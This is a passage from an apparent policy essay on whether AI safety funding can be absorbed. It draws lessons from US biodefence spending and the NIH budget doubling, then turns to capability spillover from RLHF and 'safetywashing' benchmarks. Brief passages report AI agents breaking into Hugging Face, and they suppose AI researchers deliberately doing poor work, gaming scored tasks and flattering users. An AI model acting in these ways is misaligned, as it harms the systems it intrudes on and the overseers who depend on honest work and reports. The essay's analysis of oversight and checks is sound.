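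If the defences prevent a fifth of the harm from an outbreak, the programme does more harm than good once it raises the chance of an outbreak by more than a quarter. If they prevent half, the chance would have to more than double.

A programme that is useful overall can still be too large. Suppose each laboratory raises the chance of an outbreak by 1 per cent of its original level. Research at the first ten laboratories prevents 30 per cent of the harm an outbreak would cause, and ten more laboratories raise this only to 35 per cent. Expected harm is then 77 per cent of its original level with ten laboratories and 78 per cent with twenty, so the second ten would be a mistake even if they cost nothing. Jones's model of AI spending cannot produce this result.

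In practice, the United States had nobody to do this calculation. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none was responsible for tracking all the high-containment laboratories or judging their combined risk. After the anthrax letters, each agency had built what it thought it needed with whatever money Congress approved. GAO called this understandable in an emergency, but more than seven years later there was still no estimate of how many laboratories the country needed.

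GAO examined four well-known incidents and concluded that accidents are rare but do happen, mostly through human error or failures of equipment and procedures. It also warned about insiders and the difficulty of keeping exact inventories of organisms that can multiply. This is good evidence that extra laboratories add some danger, but it doesn't show how much, and GAO did not estimate whether the danger outweighed the benefits.

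GAO asked the president's National Security Advisor to put one body in charge of these judgements. White House staff did not reply until 2012, when they disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. After safety lapses at the CDC's laboratories, GAO again found that nobody was responsible for national planning and oversight, as Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported. Agencies did act on many of GAO's other recommendations about laboratory safety, according to HSToday.

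AI safety research could add to the danger in a similar way, even when it does nothing to advance capability. Researchers need access to powerful models to study them, and each outside laboratory that holds a copy is another place where somebody could steal it. Funders could reduce this risk by paying for secure access to models on the developer's own computers. Somebody would still have to track how many people had access, and starting that would be much easier before the money arrives.

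### What the programme delivered

Biodefence money has paid for some useful medicines. Sell and Watson's list of early projects includes 120 million dollars to increase production of a newer smallpox vaccine, which is safer than older ones for people with weak immune systems. BioShield later bought 20 million doses. When mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread through the United States in 2022, health workers gave more than a million doses of this vaccine. But most of the stockpiled doses had expired by then, and supplies were short for the first few months.

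Other results were mixed. Biodefence agencies helped fund two antibody treatments for Ebola. In a trial during the 2018 to 2020 outbreak in Congo, about a third of the patients given either one died, compared with half of those given an older treatment. A smallpox drug in the American stockpile did not make mpox patients' sores heal faster in trials. BioShield's first large contract, worth 877 million dollars, was for a new anthrax vaccine that never arrived. The government cancelled the contract in 2006, but it had agreed to pay on delivery, so the main loss was time.

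Much of the spending was useful even without a biological attack. Sell and Watson found that $64.9 billion of the $78.8 billion went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as helping hospitals cope with a surge of patients. In 1998 only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a public health laboratory at level 3, and by March 2009 all 50 states had one. Some of the laboratories that worry GAO therefore also help states identify natural diseases. The $64.9 billion is a generous measure of these wider benefits because it includes the whole cost of every programme with a second purpose.

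The biodefence agencies also gave the government experience in developing and buying vaccines before Covid-19. The value of this experience is hard to estimate because nobody knows how Operation Warp Speed would have gone without it.

### The protest by microbiologists

In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter to the director of the NIH, Elias Zerhouni, from more than 750 microbiologists. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright had organised it. The letter argued that biodefence was drawing money and researchers away from more important public health problems. It compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005:

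| Subject of the research | Grants, 1996 to 2000 | Grants, 2001 to January 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely biological weapons | 33 | 497 |
| Harmless microbes used to study basic biology | 490 | 289 |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 |

Then 77 NIH scientists made similar criticisms, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers, as Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

NIAID replied that the money was new. The government had decided to spend it on biodefence, and if the NIH had not received it, another department would have. NIAID's non-biodefence budget had grown by more than 50 per cent between 2000 and 2005. Spending on tuberculosis research had doubled and spending on salmonella research had more than tripled, partly with biodefence money.

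NIAID also criticised the letter's method, because the second period was eight months shorter than the first and the count covered only four of the panels that reviewed such grants. There were 21 of these panels in 2000 and 30 by 2004. The shorter period explains only part of the fall. At the same yearly rate, a full five years would have produced about 333 grants for harmless microbes, still 32 per cent fewer than before. The missing panels are a more serious problem, because grants may have moved to panels left out of the count.

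The reply convincingly answers the main charge, that biodefence took existing money from other diseases. It is less convincing about basic bacterial research, because NIAID's "non-biodefence" budget covers a huge range of work, including HIV, and could grow while one small field shrank. The number of non-biodefence project grants also fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which NIAID blamed on rising costs and a flatter budget.

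New money also does not create experienced scientists. When NIAID was asked whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence, it answered that they would still be contributing to knowledge of infectious diseases. That answer is reasonable, but in giving it NIAID conceded that some would move.

### Did fear lead to overspending?

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, assessed the response to the 2001 attacks across all of domestic security, including policing, intelligence and airport screening, so biodefence is only a small part of their subject. They estimate that governments and companies spent an extra 690 billion dollars over the following decade, and that indirect costs, such as delays at airports, added 417 billion.

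Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, then worked out how many attacks the security measures would have to prevent to be worth their cost. They took 75 billion dollars a year of extra public spending and assumed that it lowered the risk by 45 percentage points, on top of 50 points from the measures already in place before 2001. If an average attack would cause 100 million dollars of damage, the break-even number of attempted attacks is

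$$\frac{75 \text{ billion}}{0.45 \times 0.1 \text{ billion}} \approx 1{,}667 \text{ a year}$$

That is more than four attacks every day, each about as destructive as the 2010 Times Square car bomb might have been if it had exploded. Few people would expect anything like that many, even without the extra security. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was excessive.

They say this happened because officials concentrated on the worst possible attack and neglected how unlikely it was. The Department of Homeland Security often gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for its likelihood, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would attack could score 80, ahead of a target certain to be attacked that scored 50 for vulnerability and consequences and 20 for likelihood. Multiplying the likelihood by the loss would rank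 the first target below the second. When GAO asked the department to compare the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department replied that the study would be too burdensome.

Mueller and Stewart's calculation is weakest in its assumption about the size of the attack. If each attack would cause $1 trillion of damage, the spending would break even at one attempted attack every six years, and at $5 trillion, one every thirty years. Someone who worries mainly about nuclear or biological weapons could therefore accept their method but reject their conclusion.

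Mueller and Stewart answer that most of the money goes on protection against much smaller attacks, and that officials should consider the whole range of threats. They also point out that there is plenty of data on how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do. Their reply is strong for car bombs but much weaker for an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe, because the historical record doesn't include the worst cases.

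Biodefence alone passes a similar test more easily. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of a pandemic like Covid-19 at 16 trillion dollars. At that figure, spending 6 billion a year on biodefence would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of another such pandemic by about 0.04 percentage points. An equal increase in the chance of one from laboratory accidents or theft would cancel that benefit. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the laboratories most likely to cause such an increase are those that work on contagious diseases.

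## Whether a research field can absorb a sudden rise in money

A research field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend well in a year with its existing people, organisations and ideas. Money beyond that amount tends to raise salaries, pay for weaker projects or go unspent. The limit can be high when suitable people work in neighbouring fields. NIAID's biodefence research budget grew almost fortyfold between 2001 and 2005, and the institute could spend the money because many American microbiologists could switch to biodefence.

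Funding for AI safety may soon rise about as fast, and the field has far fewer people. The best-studied precedent is the doubling of the whole NIH budget, which overlapped with the biodefence boom.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH's annual budget rose from about 14 billion dollars in 1998 to 27 billion in 2003. After adjusting for consumer prices, that was an increase of 76 per cent in five years, compared with 40 per cent over the whole decade before. Growth then stopped almost completely. By 2007 inflation in research costs had cut the budget's real value by about 11 per cent from its 2004 level, according to Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*

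At first researchers seemed to absorb the money easily. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that the NIH made 10,393 project grants in 2003, up from an average of 7,080 in the years before its budget doubled. The average grant was also 23 per cent larger in real terms. Applications rose almost as fast as grants, so the success rate stayed at about 30 per cent. The steady success rate does not show that the extra projects were as good as the old ones, because the agency would have funded roughly the same share of applications even if they were worse.

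It is harder to tell how much extra science the money bought. The number of American biomedical papers kept growing steadily after 1999, with no jump. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning led to only slightly more publications, although some losers may have found money elsewhere.

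Hur and colleagues used surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to study postdocs, researchers who have finished a doctorate and hold temporary posts. Postdocs stayed in these posts longer after the budget rose, but did not publish significantly more papers each. There were more postdocs, so their total output probably rose. Nobody knows how many papers scientists would have written without the doubling, and a count of papers is a poor measure of their importance. The evidence suggests the money bought more research, but perhaps less than a slower increase would have.

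### What happened when growth stopped

The clearest damage came after 2003. These figures from Freeman and Van Reenen cover the NIH's main grants to individual scientists and their teams:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without an earlier grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Their success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
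| Applications from people with an earlier grant | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006 the NIH made fewer of these grants to both groups than in 1998, although its budget was about twice as large. One reason is that the average award for a new project rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006.

Scientists responded to worse odds by applying more often. Those who won a grant for a new project had submitted an average of 1.7 proposals in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. They therefore spent more time writing proposals, and their colleagues spent more time reviewing them.

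Newcomers gained less than established scientists even while the NIH budget was doubling. Between 1998 and 2003, their grants rose by 11 per cent, while grants to people with an earlier award rose by 20 per cent. The average age at which scientists won their first main grant was 42.9 in 2005, up from 37.3 in the mid-1980s. Freeman and Van Reenen do not blame the doubling for this increase, because the age had been rising for decades as senior scientists ran larger laboratories staffed by postdocs. But the NIH did not use the new money to reverse the trend.

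Because a doctorate in biomedical science takes more than five years, many students who enrolled during the boom graduated just as the budget stalled. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that students chose the degree according to the pay and funding they could see when they enrolled. A 1 per cent rise in biomedical scientists' relative pay went with a 3.4 per cent rise in enrolment. Since 2006, American universities have generally awarded more doctorates in the field each year than employers have added related jobs.

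About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent to do so in the 2000s. The training of the rest was not necessarily wasted, since drug and biotechnology companies hired many of them. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed people who won fellowships between 1992 and 1994, and found that more ended up in industry than in tenured research posts.

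Universities made the problem worse. *The writing on the wall* describes how they hired more investigators, built more laboratories and made salaries depend on NIH grants, as if the budget would keep growing. The effects lasted well over a decade. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, about 60,000 people applied for NIH project grants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015, but the number who won a grant stayed at about 27,500.

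In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2024) calls the effects of the doubling of the NIH budget "mixed, at best". He recommends gradual, sustained increases and experiments to find better ways of choosing projects. He writes that even after decades of growth, the NIH has learned very little about how to spend its money most effectively.

### Why the speed of growth matters

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the boom and bust with a model that economists normally use for factories and machines. If $K_t$ is the number of researchers in year $t$, $I_t$ the number who join and $\delta$ the share who leave each year, then

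$$K_t = I_t + (1-\delta)K_{t-1}$$

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To double in five years, it has to recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year, so recruitment immediately falls by two thirds. If the field doubles over twenty years instead, recruitment peaks at about 148 a year and then falls by only a third. A field that grows quickly therefore trains many more people for jobs that soon stop appearing.

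Fast growth also costs more. A laboratory that takes on one newcomer can train that person properly, while one that takes on ten may stop doing research for months. If the cost of disruption in a year rises with the square of the number of people added, then adding $G$ people evenly over $T$ years costs

$$T \times a\left(\frac{G}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{aG^2}{T}$$

where $a$ sets the size of the cost. Doubling the field in five years therefore causes four times as much disruption as doubling it in twenty.

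This argument supports slow growth only if the work can wait. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that a sharp increase is sometimes better. Somebody who expects dangerous AI within five years cannot plan for twenty, and may decide that speed is worth the extra disruption, as General Groves did.

A sudden stop in funding is harder to defend. Foundations can avoid one more easily than the NIH could, because they can save money in good years for bad ones, while the NIH had to spend each year's budget within the year. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to every research grant to build a reserve that would support laboratories when growth slows. An AI safety funder could build a similar reserve.

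Some of a rapid increase also goes on higher pay for people who were already doing the work. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending is salaries and that the supply of scientists responds slowly to pay. If a 1 per cent rise in pay brings forth $\varepsilon$ per cent more work, then for small changes

$$\text{growth in work} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times \text{growth in spending}$$

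If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, spending 9 per cent more on salaries buys 3 per cent more research and raises pay by 6 per cent. Using American wage data, Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Subsidies also raise the pay that companies without government support must offer, so those companies do less research.

In AI safety, $\varepsilon$ is probably high for junior posts, because a small field can recruit from a very large AI industry. It is probably low for people with years of experience in safety research. A sudden rise in money would then mostly raise the pay of a few hundred people, though the higher pay might also persuade some experienced AI researchers to move into safety.

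### How many people work on AI safety

By one count, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, some 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. They were spread across a little over 100 organisations, averaging about ten people each. A similar count in 2022 found 400 people. That implies growth of 40 per cent a year, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. A trend fitted to data for technical staff since 2010 gives growth of 21 per cent a year.

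The total could be much too high or much too low. It covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics and Chinese research groups. A researcher at one American university centre, listed as having 10 people, estimated that the true number was closer to 18. Other centres on the list work mostly on different subjects. At one with 25 people, a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

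Even so, money has grown much faster than the workforce. In 2025 the nine foundations gave about 490,000 dollars for each person in the count. If the workforce grew by 21 to 40 per cent in the following year, their expected giving for 2026 is 1.2 to 1.4 million dollars per person. Many of these grants will last several years and some will pay for compute, so salaries have not tripled. But the gap suggests that organisations are receiving money faster than they can hire.

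### What is scarce

Senior researchers seem to be in short supply. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models, to investigate. The on-site team was Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. OpenAI may have wanted a small group, but few people outside the large companies could have done the job, and more grant money could not have increased their number that month.

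Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes have also struggled to keep their staff (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

Existing organisations are too small for very large grants. Redwood Research had ten people in the 2025 count. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended giving it 70 million dollars over two years, or 3.5 million a year for each of those people, so Redwood presumably expects to grow a great deal, spend heavily on compute, or both. If it succeeds, that will be good evidence that small safety organisations can expand quickly, though many expanding at once would compete for the same recruits.

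Grantmakers are scarce too. Coefficient Giving already says staff time is the main limit on its work, and Berger said the OpenAI Foundation had hired away a colleague to lead its disease programme. New donors have little time to choose projects themselves. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Kat Rosqueta, who runs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the "ignorance gap" of people who have worked long hours in one part of the technology industry.

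Donors can share grantmakers instead of each building a staff. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed more than 200 million dollars from other donors in 2025. But sharing grantmakers gives a few of them even more influence over which ideas get money.

The field also lacks some kinds of ideas. The *Singapore Consensus* lists plenty of problems that researchers could work on now, but there are far fewer proposals that many experts expect to succeed with systems much more capable than people. More funding would produce such proposals only slowly.

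### The coming wave of AI wealth

A sudden rise in money will soon test how much the AI safety field can absorb, because people and foundations that own shares in AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, counts three sources: the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of OpenAI; Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth; and Anthropic's employees. In May 2026, Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated the total at about 370 billion dollars.

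If the owners gave away 10 per cent of their 370 billion dollars each year, they would spend 37 billion annually on all causes. Berger's forecast of roughly 40 billion, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations, uses the same calculation. It could be far too high or too low. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich says that rich Americans have usually given away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. The owners would give less than 6 billion dollars a year at 1.5 per cent, and 18.5 billion at the 5 per cent that the law requires of private foundations.

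Reich also warns that donors may put their money into donor-advised funds, accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger is less worried, and believes these funds pay out about 20 per cent of their assets a year on average. Reich replies that, despite this average, some people leave their money there for a lifetime. He adds that donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have an unusually good reason to spend quickly.

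Some of the expected money has started to arrive. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised 81.3 billion dollars, more than any company before it had raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Almost all of that went to the company rather than to future donors. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares on offer, worth some 2 billion dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

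The donors' own sales will come later. Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI was also planning to list its shares when Smith interviewed Berger in late August.

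The amounts have grown since donors made their plans. When investors valued Anthropic at 380 billion dollars in February 2026, Transformer estimated that the founders' pledge was worth 37.8 billion. At the November offering price, the company's existing shares were worth about 1.1 trillion dollars, which would make the pledge worth about 110 billion, or somewhat less if the founders' share of the company has shrunk. The price rose by more than a third on the first day and could fall just as quickly.

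This dependence on share prices could give AI safety a boom and bust like the NIH's. The field already had a small one in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and organisations lost grants they had relied on from its founder's Future Fund. Anthropic's shares have real revenue behind them, so an equally complete collapse is unlikely. But a charity that doubled its staff when the share price was high might still have to dismiss the new staff if the price fell.

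Charity as a whole could absorb another 40 billion dollars, but AI safety is a much smaller field. In an opinion article for Fortune (2026), nonprofit leaders doubt that absorption will be a problem, because 1.8 million American nonprofits already spend about 600 billion dollars in donations a year and 40 billion more would be an increase of less than 7 per cent. A donor can also send almost any sum to poor households through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. AI safety has about a hundred organisations, and giving them even a tenth of the 40 billion would more than double what the nine foundations expect to give in 2026.

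### A model of the surplus

In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Pierre Chuzeville uses a model to estimate how much of the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth donors could sell, how much they would give away, and how much would go to "strict" AI safety. The model then compares that last amount with what the field could spend responsibly.

| | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
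| Strict-safety funding in 2025 | 0.22 |
| Funding in 2027 | 0.41 |
| Funding available from 2028 | 6.84 |
| What the field could use well in 2028 | 0.92 |
| What it could use well in 2035 | 14.86 |

In Chuzeville's scenario, the field cannot use all the available money until 2033, by which time about 20 billion dollars has accumulated unspent. Chuzeville does not present this as a forecast, and invites people to challenge its assumptions.

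The date of the jump is plausible. The founders can sell freely by November 2027, which makes 2028 their first full year. But employees can sell sooner, and the main version of the model leaves them out. It also leaves out existing funders, who will compete for the same researchers.

The 6.84 billion dollars looks high for 2028. It includes 3.17 billion a year from the OpenAI Foundation for strict AI safety, three times what the foundation planned to give to all causes in 2026. The founders would supply another 3.68 billion, or 4.7 per cent of the 78.3 billion assigned to them in the model. If they gave away 10 per cent a year, nearly half of their giving would have to go to AI safety to reach that amount. Transformer expects political campaigns and global health charities to get some of the money too. But Anthropic's share price has risen, so the founders are wealthier than they are in the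 model.

The estimate of what the field can use may be too low. Strict-safety funding in 2025 was about 40 per cent of what the nine foundations gave. At the same share, strict-safety funding in 2026 would be about 730 million dollars, well above the model's figure for 2027 and four fifths of what the field is estimated to be able to use in 2028. But a foundation can commit money much faster than a laboratory can spend it well, so the 2026 grants do not show that the field has absorbed the money.

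The most important assumption is how fast absorptive capacity grows. To get from 0.92 billion dollars in 2028 to 6.84 billion in 2033, it has to grow by about 50 per cent a year. Keeping the other figures and changing only that rate gives:

| Growth in capacity each year | First year the field can use all the money | Money waiting by then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2037 | 38 billion dollars |
| 50% | 2033 | 22 billion dollars |
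| 100% | 2031 | 14 billion dollars |

The technical workforce has grown by only 21 per cent a year. If the whole field grew at that rate until 2028, it would have about 1,950 people, and 6.84 billion dollars would come to 3.5 million per person. At 40 per cent a year, it would have about 3,000 people and 2.3 million per person. To absorb the money, the field would have to add researchers faster than it ever has or spend the money on something other than researchers.

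Unspent money can earn a return and remain available, so a backlog is not the same as waste. In Chuzeville's scenario, the field would catch up and use the whole reserve by about 2036. This delay is a minor problem for someone who expects the danger in twenty years, but a serious one for someone who expects it by 2030, because the field could use only about a fifth of the money available from 2028 to 2030.

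### Training people and preparing projects

Supporters of much higher spending reply that money can also increase how much a field can absorb. Funders can pay for fellowships, university posts and new organisations now, so that more people are ready when the largest sums arrive. Evidence from the NIH supports this. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that each extra NIH-funded place led to roughly one more student entering a doctoral programme in the same year.

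But newcomers need experienced people to teach them. If each senior researcher trains one newcomer to senior level every three years, the number of senior researchers doubles in that time, or grows by 26 per cent a year. To reach the 50 per cent a year in Chuzeville's scenario, each would have to train 2.4 newcomers every three years, which would leave less time for research.

Recruiting people who are already skilled is much faster than training new researchers. Experts in computer security, statistics or machine learning need to learn a new subject, but not how to do research. The AI companies already employ many such people. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that more of the company's talent would have to turn to checking that its systems are safe. If companies move staff to safety work, it could grow quickly without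 more outside researchers.

Funders can also prepare large projects before there is money for them. Advocates of such "shovel-ready" plans argue that a government frightened by an AI incident might suddenly offer billions of dollars, and that the money would go to whoever had a detailed proposal. A good plan would name the people who could start within weeks, list the first purchases, and set out the tests the project had to pass. Writing twenty plans at 500,000 dollars each would cost 10 million dollars, or 0.05% of the backlog in Chuzeville's scenario.

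Preparing these plans is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if most are never used. They would need regular revision, because the people named in them will take other jobs and new AI systems will make some of the research pointless. Plans are most useful for work that people already know how to do but cannot start quickly, such as building a secure computing centre or protecting models from theft, because they cannot supply missing ideas.

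### Compute in place of people

Compute is the easiest thing to buy in large amounts. According to Chuzeville, the field would have 5.9 billion dollars in 2028 that it could not use. That is 0.8 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, so suppliers could meet the demand. Compute also avoids the worst problem of the NIH doubling, because a laboratory that rents computers for two years can stop when the money runs out without ending anybody's career.

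More compute helps only if researchers have experiments to run on it. Suppose that doubling both people and compute doubles a field's output, and that the two contribute equally. Ten times as much compute with the same number of people would then produce about three times as much research. The gain would be smaller if the experiments need constant attention from experts.

### AI systems as safety researchers

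If AI systems could do safety research themselves, a funder could buy research directly by paying for compute. The amount of money the field could absorb might then grow as fast as companies could build data centres, and funders could spend a backlog of 20 billion dollars within a year or two.

The gain depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If people must do a share $c$ of each project, including checking the results, and AI does the rest $s$ times faster than people could, research speeds up by a factor of

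$$\frac{1}{c + (1-c)/s}$$

If people do a fifth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast, because the people's fifth would take as long as before. Any further gain has to come from speeding up the checking that people do.

Hurried checking is risky when a machine can produce weak results in huge numbers. Suppose that an AI system reports 1,000 findings, of which 100 are sound, and that reviewers accept every sound finding and catch nine tenths of the flawed ones. They will accept 190 findings, and almost half of these will be wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 findings were sound, 91 per cent of those accepted by the same reviewers would be right.

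Automated research is most promising where a computer can score the result, as in a search for faults that researchers have planted in a model. Even there, a system might find a way to score well without learning anything that applies to real faults. A computer can't score answers to questions such as whether an alignment method will still work on much more capable systems, so reviewers have to rely on argument.

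AI systems that do safety research may have the same defects that the research is supposed to detect, a further problem that medicine does not have. A system with harmful aims could also do poor work on purpose. Having a second AI system check the first helps only if they do not share the same fault, just as parallel projects help only if they would fail for different reasons. Developers can test their checks by asking one system to hide errors in its research and measuring how often reviewers find them.

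AI systems will be most useful as researchers when they are most capable, which may also be when they are most dangerous. That is a good reason to keep some money in reserve to buy their work later. But it takes years to train people to judge that work and to develop the tests they will need, so funders who are counting on automated research should pay for both now.

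## Whether safety money speeds up AI capability

Money meant for AI safety can make AI more dangerous, much as American biodefence created new risks by increasing the number of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Work funded as safety can advance AI capability, an effect called capability spillover. Developers can also label capability research as safety, divert resources promised for safety, or respond to better safeguards by building riskier systems.

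### Training from human feedback

The most disputed example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text is bad at following instructions. With RLHF, people compare pairs of its answers, and a second model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If two answers score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

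$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought most practical plans for alignment would involve people judging what AI systems do. He wanted a basic version working so that researchers could study where it fails, for example when people cannot tell whether an answer is good. But RLHF also made a better product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

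Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that training models on examples of good answers would have worked nearly as well commercially, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capability research as 10 billion dollars of investment, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. Christiano thought the public had been underestimating language models and would have realised this by the time GPT-4 came out. The two sides disagreed less once the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at 200 to 500 billion dollars, which makes 10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of the total. One estimate in the exchange was that dangerous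 AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic still thought the extra money did unusual harm, because a larger share of it went towards building very advanced systems.

Neither side had good evidence about what would have happened without RLHF. OpenAI had released one version of its model trained on highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF, and Christiano considered the difference between them modest. But OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of a product without RLHF, but relied on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

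Another commenter objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that getting a method early can still matter. But if RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, his team gave product developers the same head start as safety researchers. The work probably did speed up AI capability, plausibly by a few weeks, but that figure comes from people arguing about their own field's record.

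### When capability progress is called safety

Companies can also present ordinary capability gains as safety gains. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing". To see how easily it could happen, they took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general abilities such as mathematics and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using a statistical method that finds the direction in which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

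They then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 per cent means exactly the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
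| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |

The first three safety benchmarks tracked capability as closely as capability benchmarks usually track one another (an average correlation of 67.5 per cent). A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce an improvement in safety without doing any safety research. The last rows are more useful to a funder, because if larger models flatter their users more, ordinary progress will not solve the problem and somebody has to work on it separately.

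The formula used can matter as much as the property being measured. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a 20 per cent correlation with accuracy, and the other had a 95 per cent correlation.

The study shows what the benchmarks measure, but not how much safety money went to capability research. A property can also be important even if it correlates strongly with capability. A model with more medical knowledge will probably give less dangerous medical advice, whether its developer calls the improvement safety or capability. And a benchmark that is misleading for comparing different models can still be informative when a researcher applies a new method to one fixed model.

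The later *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that the benchmarks often disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 at not completing harmful tasks but last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. Its first place may partly reflect weakness, because the benchmark gives a model the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it.

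In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, models classify records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The link between R-Judge results and general knowledge was strong or weak depending on which score Wang and colleagues used. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and finds that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models in unrelated orders.

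A safety score may reflect capability, and even when it does not, it may not measure the kind of safety a funder wants. Paying researchers or companies based on these scores would encourage them to choose the benchmarks on which they score best.

### Promised compute and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

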